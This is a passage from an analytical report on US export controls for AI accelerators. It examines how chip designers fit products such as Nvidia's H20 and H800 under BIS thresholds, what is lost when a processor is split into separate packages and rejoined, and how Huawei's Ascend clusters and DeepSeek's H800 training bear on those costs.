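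The designer can put some of the extra area to use. Large caches count toward it and can speed up some AI work. A general-purpose processor die also counts and adds very little to TPP. For example, an accelerator die with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 350 square millimeters has a density of 5.7, which puts it in the lower tier. Adding a 350-square-millimeter general-purpose processor with a TPP of 50 brings the package to a TPP of 2,050 and a density of 2.9, which takes it out of 3A090. The customer gets a more useful product, and the accelerator die is as fast as before. This works only if the processor has non-planar transistors.

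Switched-off circuits also count as area, since BIS measures the whole die. A manufacturer can therefore lower both the TPP and the density of a large, dense chip by disabling most of its arithmetic units, without redesigning it.

### Nvidia's H20

The H20, an accelerator that Nvidia made mainly for export, shows how closely a company can fit a product to the table. Its TPP is about 2,368, and its die is the same size as the H100's:

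2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20's TPP and performance density are both just low enough to keep it out of the lower tier. Because its TPP is below 2,400, its density only has to be below 3.2. If Nvidia had made the chip about 1.4 percent faster, its TPP would have reached 2,400, the density limit would have dropped to 1.6, and the chip would have been in that tier.

To meet the limits, Nvidia cut the H20's TPP to about 15 percent of the H100's on the same amount of logic silicon. Del Sozzo et al., who collected data on 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs, place the H20 among the best chips that Nvidia could export under the 2025 version of the rules, along with two smaller chips, the L2 and L20. They calculate that the B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip exportable under those rules. Under the 2022 rules, the ratio would have been only 3.54.

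A buyer would need 24 H20s to match each B300. The H20 is cheaper, so the cost would rise much less than 24-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar, so the H20s would cost about five times as much, before the extra servers, links and electricity. That is a large extra cost, but a government or a large company could afford it for a project it considered important.

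Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory, which Del Sozzo et al. consider particularly important for AI. Nvidia could therefore cut the H20's arithmetic performance and still give it fast memory, so the chip lags less on tasks that spend most of their time reading data.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the October 2023 thresholds seem to have covered the relevant chips, because widespread smuggling then replaced legal circumvention. The smuggling is good evidence that buyers could no longer legally get the chips they most wanted. But legal circumvention continued, since Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

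The H20 lost its place as the strongest exportable Nvidia chip in December 2025, when the US government agreed to let approved customers buy the H200 on condition that it received 25 percent of the sales. Del Sozzo et al. calculate that this reduced the gap with the B300 to 3.54 times, the same as under the 2022 rules. The H200 is still far above the density thresholds, but officials became willing to license it.

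### Chips not meant for data centers

Under Note 2 to 3A090, chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not meant for data centers are also exempt from the density test. BIS wrote that it wanted to keep the new thresholds from covering more and more ordinary products as chips improve.

A 400-square-millimeter chip with a TPP of 4,700 has a performance density of about 11.8. It is in the upper tier as a data-center product, but the exemption puts the same silicon outside 3A090 as a gaming product. Four of the gaming chips would have a combined TPP of 18,800, more than an H100, so a buyer who can use them needs far fewer units than one who relies on the ten-part split.

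According to CSET, BIS accepted this because it wanted to avoid controlling chips that data centers could not easily use to train large AI systems. Gaming cards generally lack the fast links needed for large training runs. But the exemption depends on what the maker designed and advertised the card for, and a customer can still put it in a server. A company that deliberately built a "gaming" chip to be linked in large numbers would take a legal risk, because the chip's fast links would suggest it was meant for data centers.

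A non-data-center chip with a TPP above 4,800 falls under 3A090.a but remains eligible for the Notified Advanced Computing exception. CSET gives Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip as an example. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of hardware export controls, calculates a TPP of 5,284.8 for a processor of the same generation, based on a 16-bit rate of 330.3 trillion operations per second. Reducing that rate by a little over 9 percent would bring the chip's TPP below 4,800, and as a gaming product it would then be exempt from 3A090 at any performance density.

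BIS seems to have regarded the exemption as provisional. When it published the rule, it asked for comments on how to refine the parameters to exclude more chips that are of no concern for training large AI systems.

### Design studies of compliant chips

Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, identified the chip features that the US rules restrict and explored the designs still allowed. In a study of this kind, researchers vary features such as cache size and memory speed, discard the combinations that break a rule, and estimate how fast the others would run a given task.

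The task was inference, which means running a trained language model. Inference has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decoding, it produces the answer piece by piece and rereads the model's data from memory for each piece. The best compliant designs were 4 percent better than a restricted chip at prefill and 27 percent better at decoding.

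The difference between the two figures makes sense if the rules limit arithmetic more tightly than memory. A designer who has reached the TPP limit can do little more for prefill, but can still speed up decoding with faster memory. The study also considered the 2022 limit on data transfer, so some chips that pass the density test may not achieve these gains. For example, a chip with the H20's TPP could hardly match an H100 at prefill, since it has less than a sixth of the H100's peak arithmetic performance.

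Ning and Wentzlaff also studied how well a regulator can predict a chip's performance from its specifications. Chips with the same theoretical arithmetic speed can perform very differently on a real task. When the researchers combined that speed with limits on the chip's architecture, the spread of results narrowed by a factor of up to 42.4. That figure is the best case, but it suggests that a regulator could target AI performance much more precisely than with TPP alone.

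They propose using such features instead of the marketing test for data-center chips. A regulator could define an architecture that works well for games but is inherently poor at AI, and exempt chips that follow it. This would make it harder to sell AI hardware under a gaming label. But the regulator would have to keep the definition up to date, because developers adapt their software to the chips they can get.

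### The objection about newer manufacturing processes

The density limit is stricter on chips made with a newer manufacturing process, even when they are no more powerful. Suppose a company makes a data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 700 square millimeters. Its density is 2.9, so it is outside 3A090. If the company moves the same design to a newer process that shrinks it to 300 square millimeters, the TPP is still 2,000, but the density rises to 6.7 and the chip needs a full license.

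The density rule runs against normal engineering practice. Designers have traditionally tried to get the most performance from the least power and die area, because die area largely determines what a chip costs to make (Ning, 2025, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*). Under the rule, a company may have to use more silicon than its product needs. In a talk at EPFL, Ning argued that the existing rules make manufacturing more expensive (2025, *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability*). Nvidia's H20, for example, uses as much logic silicon as a chip with almost seven times its TPP.

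One reply draws on CSET's description of density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, which helps separate newer, more efficient chips from older ones. Advanced chips usually use less energy for the same work, which makes training large models cheaper. These costs matter to a buyer who combines thousands of chips. On this view, the company in the example has made a chip that is better suited to large clusters, and BIS intended to control it.

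The reply is convincing for chips that a designer has moved from one process to another, but density is only a rough proxy. The H20 and the H100 come from the same generation of Nvidia designs, yet their densities are 2.9 and 19.4. Density also depends on the number format. The B300 has a TPP of 56,000 at 4 bits but only 36,000 at 8 bits, so Nvidia could lower its density by more than a third by removing the 4-bit mode, without changing the manufacturing process.

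The extra silicon can also help the regulator by limiting the total supply of computing power. A standard wafer is 300 millimeters across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters. Ignoring edge waste and defects, it would yield about 1.4 million TPP if filled with H100 dies and about 206,000 if filled with H20 dies. If advanced manufacturing capacity is scarce, a company that has to sell low-density chips can supply much less computing power in total, however many packages its customers connect. Chips below a TPP of 1,600 also escape this constraint, because their makers can use the densest design available.

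## What is lost when a processor is split and rejoined

When a designer splits an H100 into ten packages, each too small to fall under entry 3A090, data that used to cross a few millimeters of silicon has to travel between packages, which takes more time and energy. Splitting also has an advantage, because factories waste less silicon when they make small dies.

### What smaller dies save

If defects fall on the wafer at random, the share of dies without one, called the yield, is about

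yield = exp(−D × A)

where D is the average number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die. The table applies this to the H100's die and to a tenth of it. A density of 0.1 is plausible for a mature manufacturing process and 0.3 for a poor one.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of the whole die (8.14 cm²) | Yield of a tenth (0.814 cm²) | Good silicon per wafer after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
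| 0.1 | 44% | 92% | 2.1 times as much |
| 0.3 | 9% | 78% | 9.0 times as much |

Most of the gain in yield comes from the first few cuts. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, half-size dies yield 67 percent and quarter-size dies yield 82 percent.

The real saving is smaller, partly because defects tend to cluster and so spoil fewer dies than the formula implies. *Cost-Aware Exploration for Chiplet-Based Architecture with Advanced Packaging Technologies* (Tang and Xie, 2022) uses a version of the formula that accounts for clustering, (1 + A × D ÷ α)^−α, which approaches the exponential as α grows. With α = 3, the gains in the table fall to 1.9 and 4.7 times. Manufacturers can also disable faulty blocks, so a large die with one defect can often still be sold.

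If the designer puts the small dies back into one package, assembly uses up part of the saving. Suppose each die after the first bonds successfully 99 percent of the time. A ten-die package then succeeds 0.99⁹, or 91 percent, of the time, and each failure wastes ten good dies. Tang and Xie calculated that splitting improved cost efficiency by 34, 48 and 77 percent for processors with 5, 10 and 50 billion transistors. The best designs had two, four and eight core dies, respectively. Some of that gain came from moving the connection circuits to a cheaper process, and the calculation leaves out testing and cooling. Still, it suggests that cutting a chip into ten or 36 parts for legal reasons goes further than cost alone would justify.

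Yield has probably shaped Huawei's Ascend accelerators. CSET thinks the second generation had fewer active cores either because yields were low or because Huawei chose a smaller die to make more chips with limited factory capacity. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. The research group Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies, because many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, while Huawei expects to get most of the 950's from SMIC, a less advanced Chinese manufacturer. At 0.3 defects per square centimeter, the formula gives a yield of 14 percent for the larger die and 30 percent for the smaller, so each wafer produces 2.2 times as much good silicon with the smaller die.

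### Links in a package, on a board and across racks

A link's most important properties are its bandwidth, its delay and the energy it uses per bit. Engineers give the energy in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and one picojoule per bit equals one watt for every trillion bits per second. Manufacturers often add up both directions when they advertise bandwidth, but the table counts one direction.

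| Position of the two units | Bandwidth per unit, each way | Delay | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies in one package | 270 GB/s (Ascend 910C) to 5,000 GB/s (Nvidia Blackwell) | 10 to 60 nanoseconds | Up to about 1.6 picojoules |
| Packages on one board | 390 GB/s (910C) to 900 GB/s (Blackwell) | Several hundred nanoseconds (estimate) | 5 to 10 picojoules (estimate) |
| Boards on the same fast network, across one or more racks | 390 GB/s (910C) to 900 GB/s (Blackwell) | 1 to 3 microseconds | As on a board for copper, more than 17 picojoules for plug-in optics |
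| Boards on the ordinary data-center network | 50 GB/s (910C) to 100 GB/s (Blackwell) | Several microseconds (estimate) | As for optics, plus more switches |

Dies in one package sit side by side, so designers can run thousands of short wires between them. Nvidia advertises 10 terabytes per second, counting both directions, for the link between the two dies of a Blackwell GPU. The link in Huawei's 910C is much slower. The first version of *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written by Huawei engineers, gave 270 gigabytes per second each way, a figure that Huawei later removed.

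Published measurements of energy and delay come mostly from research chips. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Occamy, a processor from ETH Zurich with two dies in one package. The link between the dies used 1.6 picojoules per bit and had a delay of 61 clock cycles, or 61 nanoseconds at the chip's normal speed. It carried only 8 gigabytes per second but took up 11 percent of each die. The engineers planned a link 16 times as fast for their next design, Ramora.

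On a board, signals travel through centimeters of copper and need stronger transmitters. The H100 can transfer 450 gigabytes per second in each direction over NVLink, and Blackwell can transfer 900. The 910C can exchange about 390 gigabytes per second with other packages, more than its two dies can exchange with each other.

Connections across a rack can be as fast as those within a board. According to Epoch AI, the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's Blackwell rack can each send 900 gigabytes per second to the others at the same time, through copper cables. Bandwidth drops to a ninth of that, 100 gigabytes per second, for traffic leaving the rack. The large loss therefore occurs at the edge of the fast network, and the manufacturer decides where that edge is. A buyer whose parts all fit on that network can place them on separate boards without losing bandwidth.

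Copper limits how far that network can extend. It can connect two cabinets at most, as Huawei's Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, told customers, so Huawei uses optical links between racks. These need much more energy. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) describes a planned system of 4,096 chips in which 5,500 optical units, mounted close to the processors, replace 40,000 plug-in modules of 800 gigabits per second each. Huawei says this saves more than 550 kilowatts:

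550,000 W ÷ (40,000 × 800 billion bits per second) ≈ 17 picojoules per bit

The saving is about 134 watts per accelerator. The plug-in modules must use even more than that, because the new units also need power, so optical links are a large item in such a system's power budget.

### Why ten parts need three times as much data

AI models consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so the losses from splitting a matrix multiplication are a good guide to the losses from splitting a processor. Suppose that p units, arranged in a square grid, multiply two N × N matrices. Each unit computes one N/√p × N/√p block of the result.

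The block has N²/p entries. Each entry takes N multiplications and about N additions, so the unit performs 2N³/p operations. To do this, it needs N/√p full rows of the first matrix and N/√p full columns of the second. Each row or column has N numbers, so the unit needs 2N²/√p numbers in all. Dividing by the number of operations gives the data needed per operation:

(2N²/√p) ÷ (2N³/p) = √p ÷ N

If the designer splits each of the p units into s parts, there are s × p units, and the ratio rises from √p ÷ N to √(sp) ÷ N, which is √s times as high. Splitting each unit into ten parts makes the ratio about 3.2 times as high.

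Small blocks reuse data less than large ones. A unit with a large block fetches a row once and uses it for many columns. When ten small units split the same work, several of them need copies of the same row.

Take N = 16,384, the width of Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, and 64 H100s using 16-bit numbers. Each H100 performs 137 billion operations, which takes 0.139 milliseconds at its peak rate, and needs 134 megabytes of data in that time. If the designer splits each H100 into ten, the requirements change as follows:

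| | One H100 | One of ten parts | All ten parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 137 billion | 13.7 billion | 137 billion |
| Time at peak speed | 0.139 ms | 0.139 ms | 0.139 ms |
| Data needed | 134 MB | 42 MB | 424 MB |
| Bandwidth needed | 966 GB/s | 306 GB/s | 3,056 GB/s |

Each part can manage with a link about a third as fast as the original's, but the buyer needs ten of these links, and their combined speed is about 3.2 times that of the original's link. Each processor also stores some of the data from the start. Excluding that data from the amount transferred raises the factor in this example from 3.2 to 3.5.

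Even undivided H100s would have to wait for data in this task, since their links carry only 450 gigabytes per second each way. The data needed per operation falls as the matrix size N grows, and increasing N by a factor of √s cancels the effect of the split. Units can also fetch the next block while they compute the current one. The extra traffic then uses energy but adds no time, as long as the links deliver each block before it is needed.

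The penalty is much larger when software divides the work poorly. *Hecaton* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to divide the training of a language model among many dies. In Megatron, a common method that cuts each matrix in one direction only, each die transfers almost the same amount of data however many dies share the job. With ten times as many dies, each does a tenth of the work, so the data transferred per operation rises about tenfold. To keep the increase to √s, about 3.2-fold in this case, a buyer would have to reorganize the software around a grid.

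Splitting the caches has a similar effect on memory traffic. A cache that holds M numbers lets a processor use each number roughly √M times before fetching it from memory again, so a part with a tenth of the cache must fetch about 3.2 times as much data from its memory to do the same work.

### Energy, packages and memory as the binding costs

It might seem that ten small dies would lack the space for three times as much bandwidth, since links attach along the edge of a die. But the total edge grows at the same rate as the traffic. A square die of area A has a perimeter of 4√A. Splitting it into s square dies gives a total of

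s × 4√(A/s) = √s × 4√A

Splitting the H100's die increases the total edge length from 114 to 361 millimeters, so each millimeter doesn't have to carry more data than before. However, links to memory compete for the same space.

Energy has no such compensation, because every extra bit costs the same as the others. Here is the power that the links would need in the example above, if all ten parts worked at full speed:

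| Energy per bit | Undivided H100 | Ten parts | Extra power, relative to the H100's 700 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 picojoules (one package) | 12 W | 39 W | 4% |
| 7 picojoules (one board) | 54 W | 171 W | 17% |
| 17 picojoules (plug-in optics) | 131 W | 416 W | 41% |

Packaging costs rise too. In Tang and Xie's model, the cost of a package includes a fixed amount and grows with the package's area and number of pins. A company that sells ten packages pays the fixed amount ten times, and buys more pins because the total bandwidth is higher.

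High-bandwidth memory comes in stacks that a designer cannot freely divide. The H100 has five working stacks. Ten packages would need at least ten stacks of that size, unless the company used smaller stacks or a slower kind of memory. The buyer would get extra memory and bandwidth for the money, but high-bandwidth memory is scarce. Epoch AI considers it the main bottleneck for Huawei's production in 2026, and thinks the Ascend 950PR, one of two versions of the 950, uses slower memory for this reason.

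Similar problems have stopped a product before. In 2022 Nvidia announced Ranger, a system that joined 256 H100s in one fast network. According to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, it never went into production because its optical links and two layers of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Nvidia gave up for commercial reasons, which might not stop a government.

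### Experiments with processors made of many dies

Researchers have built or simulated many multi-die processors, but their headline figures rarely measure what is lost by splitting a processor. Most compare better and worse ways of using the same dies.

In Hecaton, a typical example, Huang and colleagues simulated training on packages of 16 to 1,024 small dies, each about 30 square millimeters. Their grid method was up to 5.29 times as fast as Megatron's and up to 3.46 times as energy-efficient. With denser wiring between the dies, the speed advantage fell to 3.00 times because Megatron's heavy traffic slowed it less. These results show how much software can recover after a split, but they don't include a comparison with one large die, which nobody could print at that total size.

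The simulation also helps separate the effects of delay and bandwidth. With a delay of 10 nanoseconds per link, waiting for signals took at most 7.7 percent of the total time, even with 1,024 dies. The volume of data mattered much more. When the researchers enlarged the model and the number of dies together, the time per step stayed nearly constant, as expected from the √p ÷ N ratio.

Huang and colleagues warn that their method would perform much worse on clusters of ordinary GPUs, where the slower links between servers delay traffic on the faster links inside each server. An H100 split into ten parts across several boards could have the same problem unless one uniform network connected all the parts.

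*Hemlet* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups of 2.41 to 5.74 times for image-recognition models on a simulated multi-die system. The baseline is also a multi-die system, but it distributes the work in a simpler way. The paper states that chiplet designs perform worse than a single die because of the traffic between dies, and it presents its techniques as a way to compensate for that loss.

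Results measured on real silicon range from bad to very good. Huang and colleagues report that communication took more than half of the running time, including overhead, on Simba, an earlier research chip with 36 dies in a package. Occamy, which has two dies, kept its arithmetic units busy 89 percent of the time on dense matrix multiplication, which Scheffler and colleagues call competitive with leading processors, and between 42 and 83 percent of the time on less regular tasks. Each of Occamy's dies has its own memory, so the cores could do most of their work without using the slow link between dies. Occamy is therefore good evidence that a processor can be split in two with almost no loss of performance on a suitable task, but only weak evidence about tasks that need constant exchange between the dies.

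The split is still measurable in commercial chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, timed how long each core of an Ascend 950PR took to read the same memory addresses. The cores fell into two groups with different timing patterns, one for each die. Software for such a chip runs faster if it keeps data close to the cores that use it, even though the buyer sees one accelerator.

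### Huawei's systems at full scale

Huawei combines weaker chips on a larger scale than any other company. It does so because it cannot make stronger ones, not to stay under a US limit on what it may build. But it faces almost the same engineering problem as a buyer with split accelerators, and has had years to work on it.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
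| Logic dies | 2 × 665 mm² | 2 × 400 mm² | 1 × 814 mm² | 2 × about 800 mm² |
| TPP | About 12,000 | About 8,000 | 15,832 | 56,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Link to other packages, each way | 0.39 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |

The 950 has a lower TPP than the chip it replaces because Huawei reduced the logic area by 40 percent. It reaches 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, and its links are about 2.5 times as fast as its predecessor's. Huawei gave up performance per chip and put more effort into connecting the chips, as a company splitting its accelerators would.

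The first large system of this kind was CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of the 910C chips in 16 racks. Twelve racks hold 48 servers with eight chips each, and the other four hold only switches. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3 percent lower than inside a server and that the extra delay is under a microsecond, so a chip's location has little effect on how quickly it can exchange data with the others.

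Patel and colleagues compared Huawei's CloudMatrix cluster with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Each 910C has about a third of the performance of a Blackwell GPU, but the cluster has more than five times as many chips. It delivers 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, almost double the Nvidia rack, and has 3.6 times as much memory. It also draws 4.1 times as much power, which is about 2.5 times as much per operation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the efficiency gap at 2.3 times.

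Most of that gap probably comes from the older manufacturing process of the Ascend dies rather than from splitting. CloudMatrix 384 uses 6,912 optical modules of 400 gigabits per second, which would draw about 47 kilowatts at 17 picojoules per bit. If the Nvidia rack uses roughly 130 kilowatts, the Huawei system uses about 530, so the modules account for about 9 percent of its power. Huawei chose a simpler type of module that needs less power, which lowers that share, but including the switches raises it. A company that split an H100 would keep Nvidia's modern process and avoid the part of the penalty that comes from older manufacturing.

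The 950 generation goes much further, with its largest system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connecting up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets and delivering 8 million trillion 8-bit operations per second. Xu gives a delay of 2.1 microseconds. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), a report on a trade fair in July 2026, describes a working unit of 1,024 chips with a round-trip delay of 3 microseconds. TechNode reports that by September customers had deployed more than 1,000 of the 910C systems and the first 950 systems were in commercial use.

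At 8,192 chips, Huawei can no longer give every chip full bandwidth to every other. Epoch AI describes a hierarchy of 64 chips in a rack, 1,024 in a pod and eight pods in the system. Each chip can send the advertised terabyte per second into the network, but traffic to a distant pod may have to share crowded links. Huawei has not published figures showing how much bandwidth remains between distant chips. It plans to reach the same total performance with 4,096 of the stronger Ascend 960 chips as soon as it can make them.

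Single chips also have modest performance per watt. TrendForce reports that the Atlas 350, a card with one 950PR, consumes 600 watts. Even if the card reaches the chip's full TPP of 8,000, it delivers only 13 TPP per watt, compared with 23 for the 2022 H100 module. The 950PR does better against Nvidia's H20. *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (Uko, 2026) reports Huawei's claim of 2.87 times the H20's performance in running models, for about 1.5 times the power.

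### Training and serving

Training a model and serving it to users put different demands on the links. In training, thousands of accelerators process large batches and then combine their results before the next step. Large batches mean large matrices, so each number is used in many calculations, which favors splitting. But one slow link or failed part delays all the accelerators, because they have to stay synchronized.

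Reliability may be the bigger problem. According to the trade-fair report, Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs stopped 419 times in 54 days, or almost eight times a day. If Meta had used ten times as many parts and each failed as often as a whole GPU, the run would have stopped about 78 times a day. Smaller parts should fail less often, but every extra package, cable and optical module can also fail.

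Splitting a processor hurts serving less than training, because a company can run many separate copies of a model and a failure stops only one of them. Decoding speed also depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and ten packages, each with its own memory, may have more total bandwidth than the original chip.

Many current models suit a split machine particularly well. DeepSeek-R1, for example, contains hundreds of sub-networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or word fragment). On CloudMatrix 384, Zuo and colleagues placed one expert on each of 320 dies. The added delay hardly mattered because, with about 60 layers and two exchanges per layer, an extra microsecond per exchange adds 0.12 milliseconds to each token, against a target of 50 milliseconds.

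Each 910C produced 1,943 tokens per second in this test, or 1.29 for every trillion operations per second of peak performance. DeepSeek reported 1,850 tokens per second, or about 0.93 by the same measure, for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. The comparison somewhat favors Huawei, since the 910C has about a quarter more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic performance and Huawei's engineers ran the test. It also leaves out electricity use. Even so, the system's 768 small dies used their arithmetic capacity about as well as Nvidia's hardware, which is strong evidence that split processors can serve models efficiently.

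The evidence on training is weaker. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames immature software more than the links. The software may be improving. In September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its software tools, and Shan and Patel already call Huawei's software well developed.

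Huawei's forecasts show the same difference. Xu expected the 8,192-chip system to serve models 26.5 times as fast as the 384-chip one and to train them 17 times as fast. For both tasks, its peak performance is about 27 times as high if each system runs at the lowest precision it is likely to use, so serving would lose almost none of that increase and training would lose more than a third. These figures are a manufacturer's projections from before the system existed, and training does not benefit fully from lower precision, so the links may cause only part of that loss.

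### How large the penalty is

None of these studies compared a finished accelerator with the same circuits split into separate packages, so the following estimates combine the √s calculation, the energy figures and Huawei's experience. They assume modern dies, an accelerator split into about ten separately packaged parts, software written for the split design, and a link to each part fast enough for its share of the traffic.

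| Where the parts connect | Speed lost in training | Speed lost in serving | Extra power | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One package, two to four dies | 0–10% | 0–5% | 1–5% | High |
| One board or a few neighboring boards | 10–30% | 5–20% | 10–25% | Moderate |
| Several racks with optical links | 20–45% | 5–25% | 20–50% | Low |

Software is the largest source of uncertainty. Using a method that splits matrices along one dimension could triple the traffic the estimates assume and slow training to less than half speed. Very large models would push the losses toward the lower end of each range. Electricity prices also matter. Patel and colleagues argue that China has plenty of power and is short of silicon, so a Chinese buyer might hardly mind the extra consumption.

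A buyer who wanted the training speed of 1,000 H100s would need between 11,000 and 14,000 one-tenth parts mounted on boards, instead of the 10,000 that would be enough if splitting caused no loss of speed. The extra parts would probably cost less than the packages, memory and links needed to connect them all.

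## Accelerators redesigned to fit a limit, 2022 to 2026

A buyer who rejoins an accelerator split into ten parts might lose only 10 to 30 percent of its training speed, so splitting is a realistic way around a per-chip limit. But designers have nearly always found an easier way, mostly by keeping the processor whole and slowing whichever feature the rule at the time measured.

| Product | Rule in force | Main change | Type |
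|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | October 2022 | Slower links to other chips | Slowed |
| Biren BR100, revised | October 2022 | Slightly slower links | Slowed |
| Nvidia H20 | October 2023 | Much less arithmetic on a full-sized die | Slowed |
| Nvidia L2 | October 2023 | Less arithmetic on a small die | Small and slowed |
| Nvidia RTX 4090D | October 2023 | 11 percent fewer cores | Slowed |
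| Nvidia B30A (proposed) | Above every threshold | One die instead of two | Split, or merely smaller |

There is very little public evidence that companies have split accelerators solely to avoid a limit. Only the B30A comes close, and Nvidia may have planned it for other reasons. The lack of clear examples is only weak evidence that companies would not split accelerators, because until now they have had cheaper options and they rarely publish their reasons for a design.

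### The 2022 test on data transfer

The first version of 3A090, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the performance scale that BIS later named TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. That rate was the total in both directions over all connections except those to volatile memory.

The second condition targeted the rejoining of split chips, since chips with slow links are less useful in a large training cluster. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by failing either one. On paper, the 2022 rule allowed an H100 to be split into four chips, each with a TPP of 3,958 and the H100's full links, which together would have had four times the original's total link speed.

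Nvidia stayed under the limit by reducing the bandwidth between chips rather than their arithmetic performance. The A800 is an A100, the flagship before the H100, with eight working NVLink connections instead of 12. The H800 is an H100 with eight instead of 18. Each NVLink connection carries 50 gigabytes per second, and the standard PCIe connection adds to the total bandwidth.

| Chip | TPP | NVLink (GB/s) | PCIe (GB/s) | Total (GB/s) | Covered in 2022? |
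|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 64 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 64 | 464 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 128 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 128 | 528 | No |

The rule also covered chips that customers could program to reach 600 gigabytes per second, so a software setting was not enough. Nvidia said that customers could not program the A800 to exceed the limit. It announced the A800 in November 2022, a month after the rule. It could move that quickly only because the change needed no new silicon. Splitting the die would have taken a new design and probably years of work.

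Biren, a chip company in Shanghai, made a smaller cut. Its BR100 had two dies in one package, a TPP of about 16,400 and a total transfer rate of 640 gigabytes per second. The Financial Times reported in November 2022 that Biren had lowered the listed rate to 576. The difference of 64 matches the rate of one of the chip's eight links to other packages, so Biren had probably given up one link. Biren evidently left the 896 gigabytes per second between the two dies out of the total, so it was counting the package as one chip.

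Biren designed the two-die BR100 before the rule existed. In August 2022 it also announced the BR104, a single-die version with half the performance. The BR104's TPP of about 8,200 was far above the performance limit that BIS set two months later. The BR104 is a good example of a company selling a single-die version of a two-die chip for ordinary commercial reasons.

The lower rate did little to help Biren. Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that TSMC had stopped making the company's chips. A year later, BIS added Biren to the Entity List.

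### Why BIS dropped the test

BIS removed the data-transfer condition in October 2023. CSET notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this parameter. The A800 and H800 then needed a license because of their TPP alone.

The link test had kept gaming chips out of the 2022 rule regardless of their computing power. The data-center exemption that replaced it had a drawback, because it relied on officials' judgment instead of a property that engineers can measure.

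To cover the H800 by lowering the 600 GB/s limit instead, BIS would have needed a much lower limit, because the chip was already well below 600. The new limit would also have had to allow for the standard connections that ordinary servers use.

### DeepSeek's training on H800s

The best evidence about slow links came a year after BIS dropped the test. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on 2,048 H800s. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or less than two months.

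To avoid the slow links, DeepSeek's engineers gave each GPU different layers and expert sub-networks. They did not use tensor parallelism, a common method in which the GPUs in one server divide each matrix and constantly exchange results.

Experts also create traffic, because the GPUs have to send each token to the experts that will process it. DeepSeek estimated that communication between servers would have taken about as long as the computation. It limited each token to experts on at most four servers, and scheduled the work so that GPUs transferred the data for one batch while computing another. Managing the transfers took up 20 of each GPU's 132 blocks of computing circuitry, or 15 percent.

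The restricted NVLink connections were not the bottleneck, because they were still faster than the network between servers. DeepSeek gives usable speeds of 160 gigabytes per second for NVLink and 50 for the network. A token that had crossed the network could therefore reach an average of 3.2 experts inside each server without further delay. Across four servers, that allowed about 13 experts per token, and the model used eight.

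A rough calculation shows how well the H800s performed. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Dividing this by the GPU-hours gives about 343 trillion useful operations per second for each H800. Meta reported 380 to 430 trillion for its Llama 3.1 training on H100s with full-speed links. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers Meta used, so its loss of efficiency was larger than the difference between these figures. But models with many experts are harder to run efficiently, and the calculation leaves out some of DeepSeek's work.

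DeepSeek's result with the H800 is relevant to splitting, even though the H800 was not split. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but the H100's NVLink is 2.25 times as fast. Under the √s rule for matrix multiplication, a buyer would face the same shortage of link speed after splitting each H100 into about five parts (√5 ≈ 2.24) without adding link capacity. DeepSeek's result is strong evidence that skilled engineers can train a leading model despite such a shortage if they design the model around it. It is weaker evidence that a buyer with standard software could do so, or that anyone could with parts whose links are ten times too slow.

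### Slowed chips after October 2023

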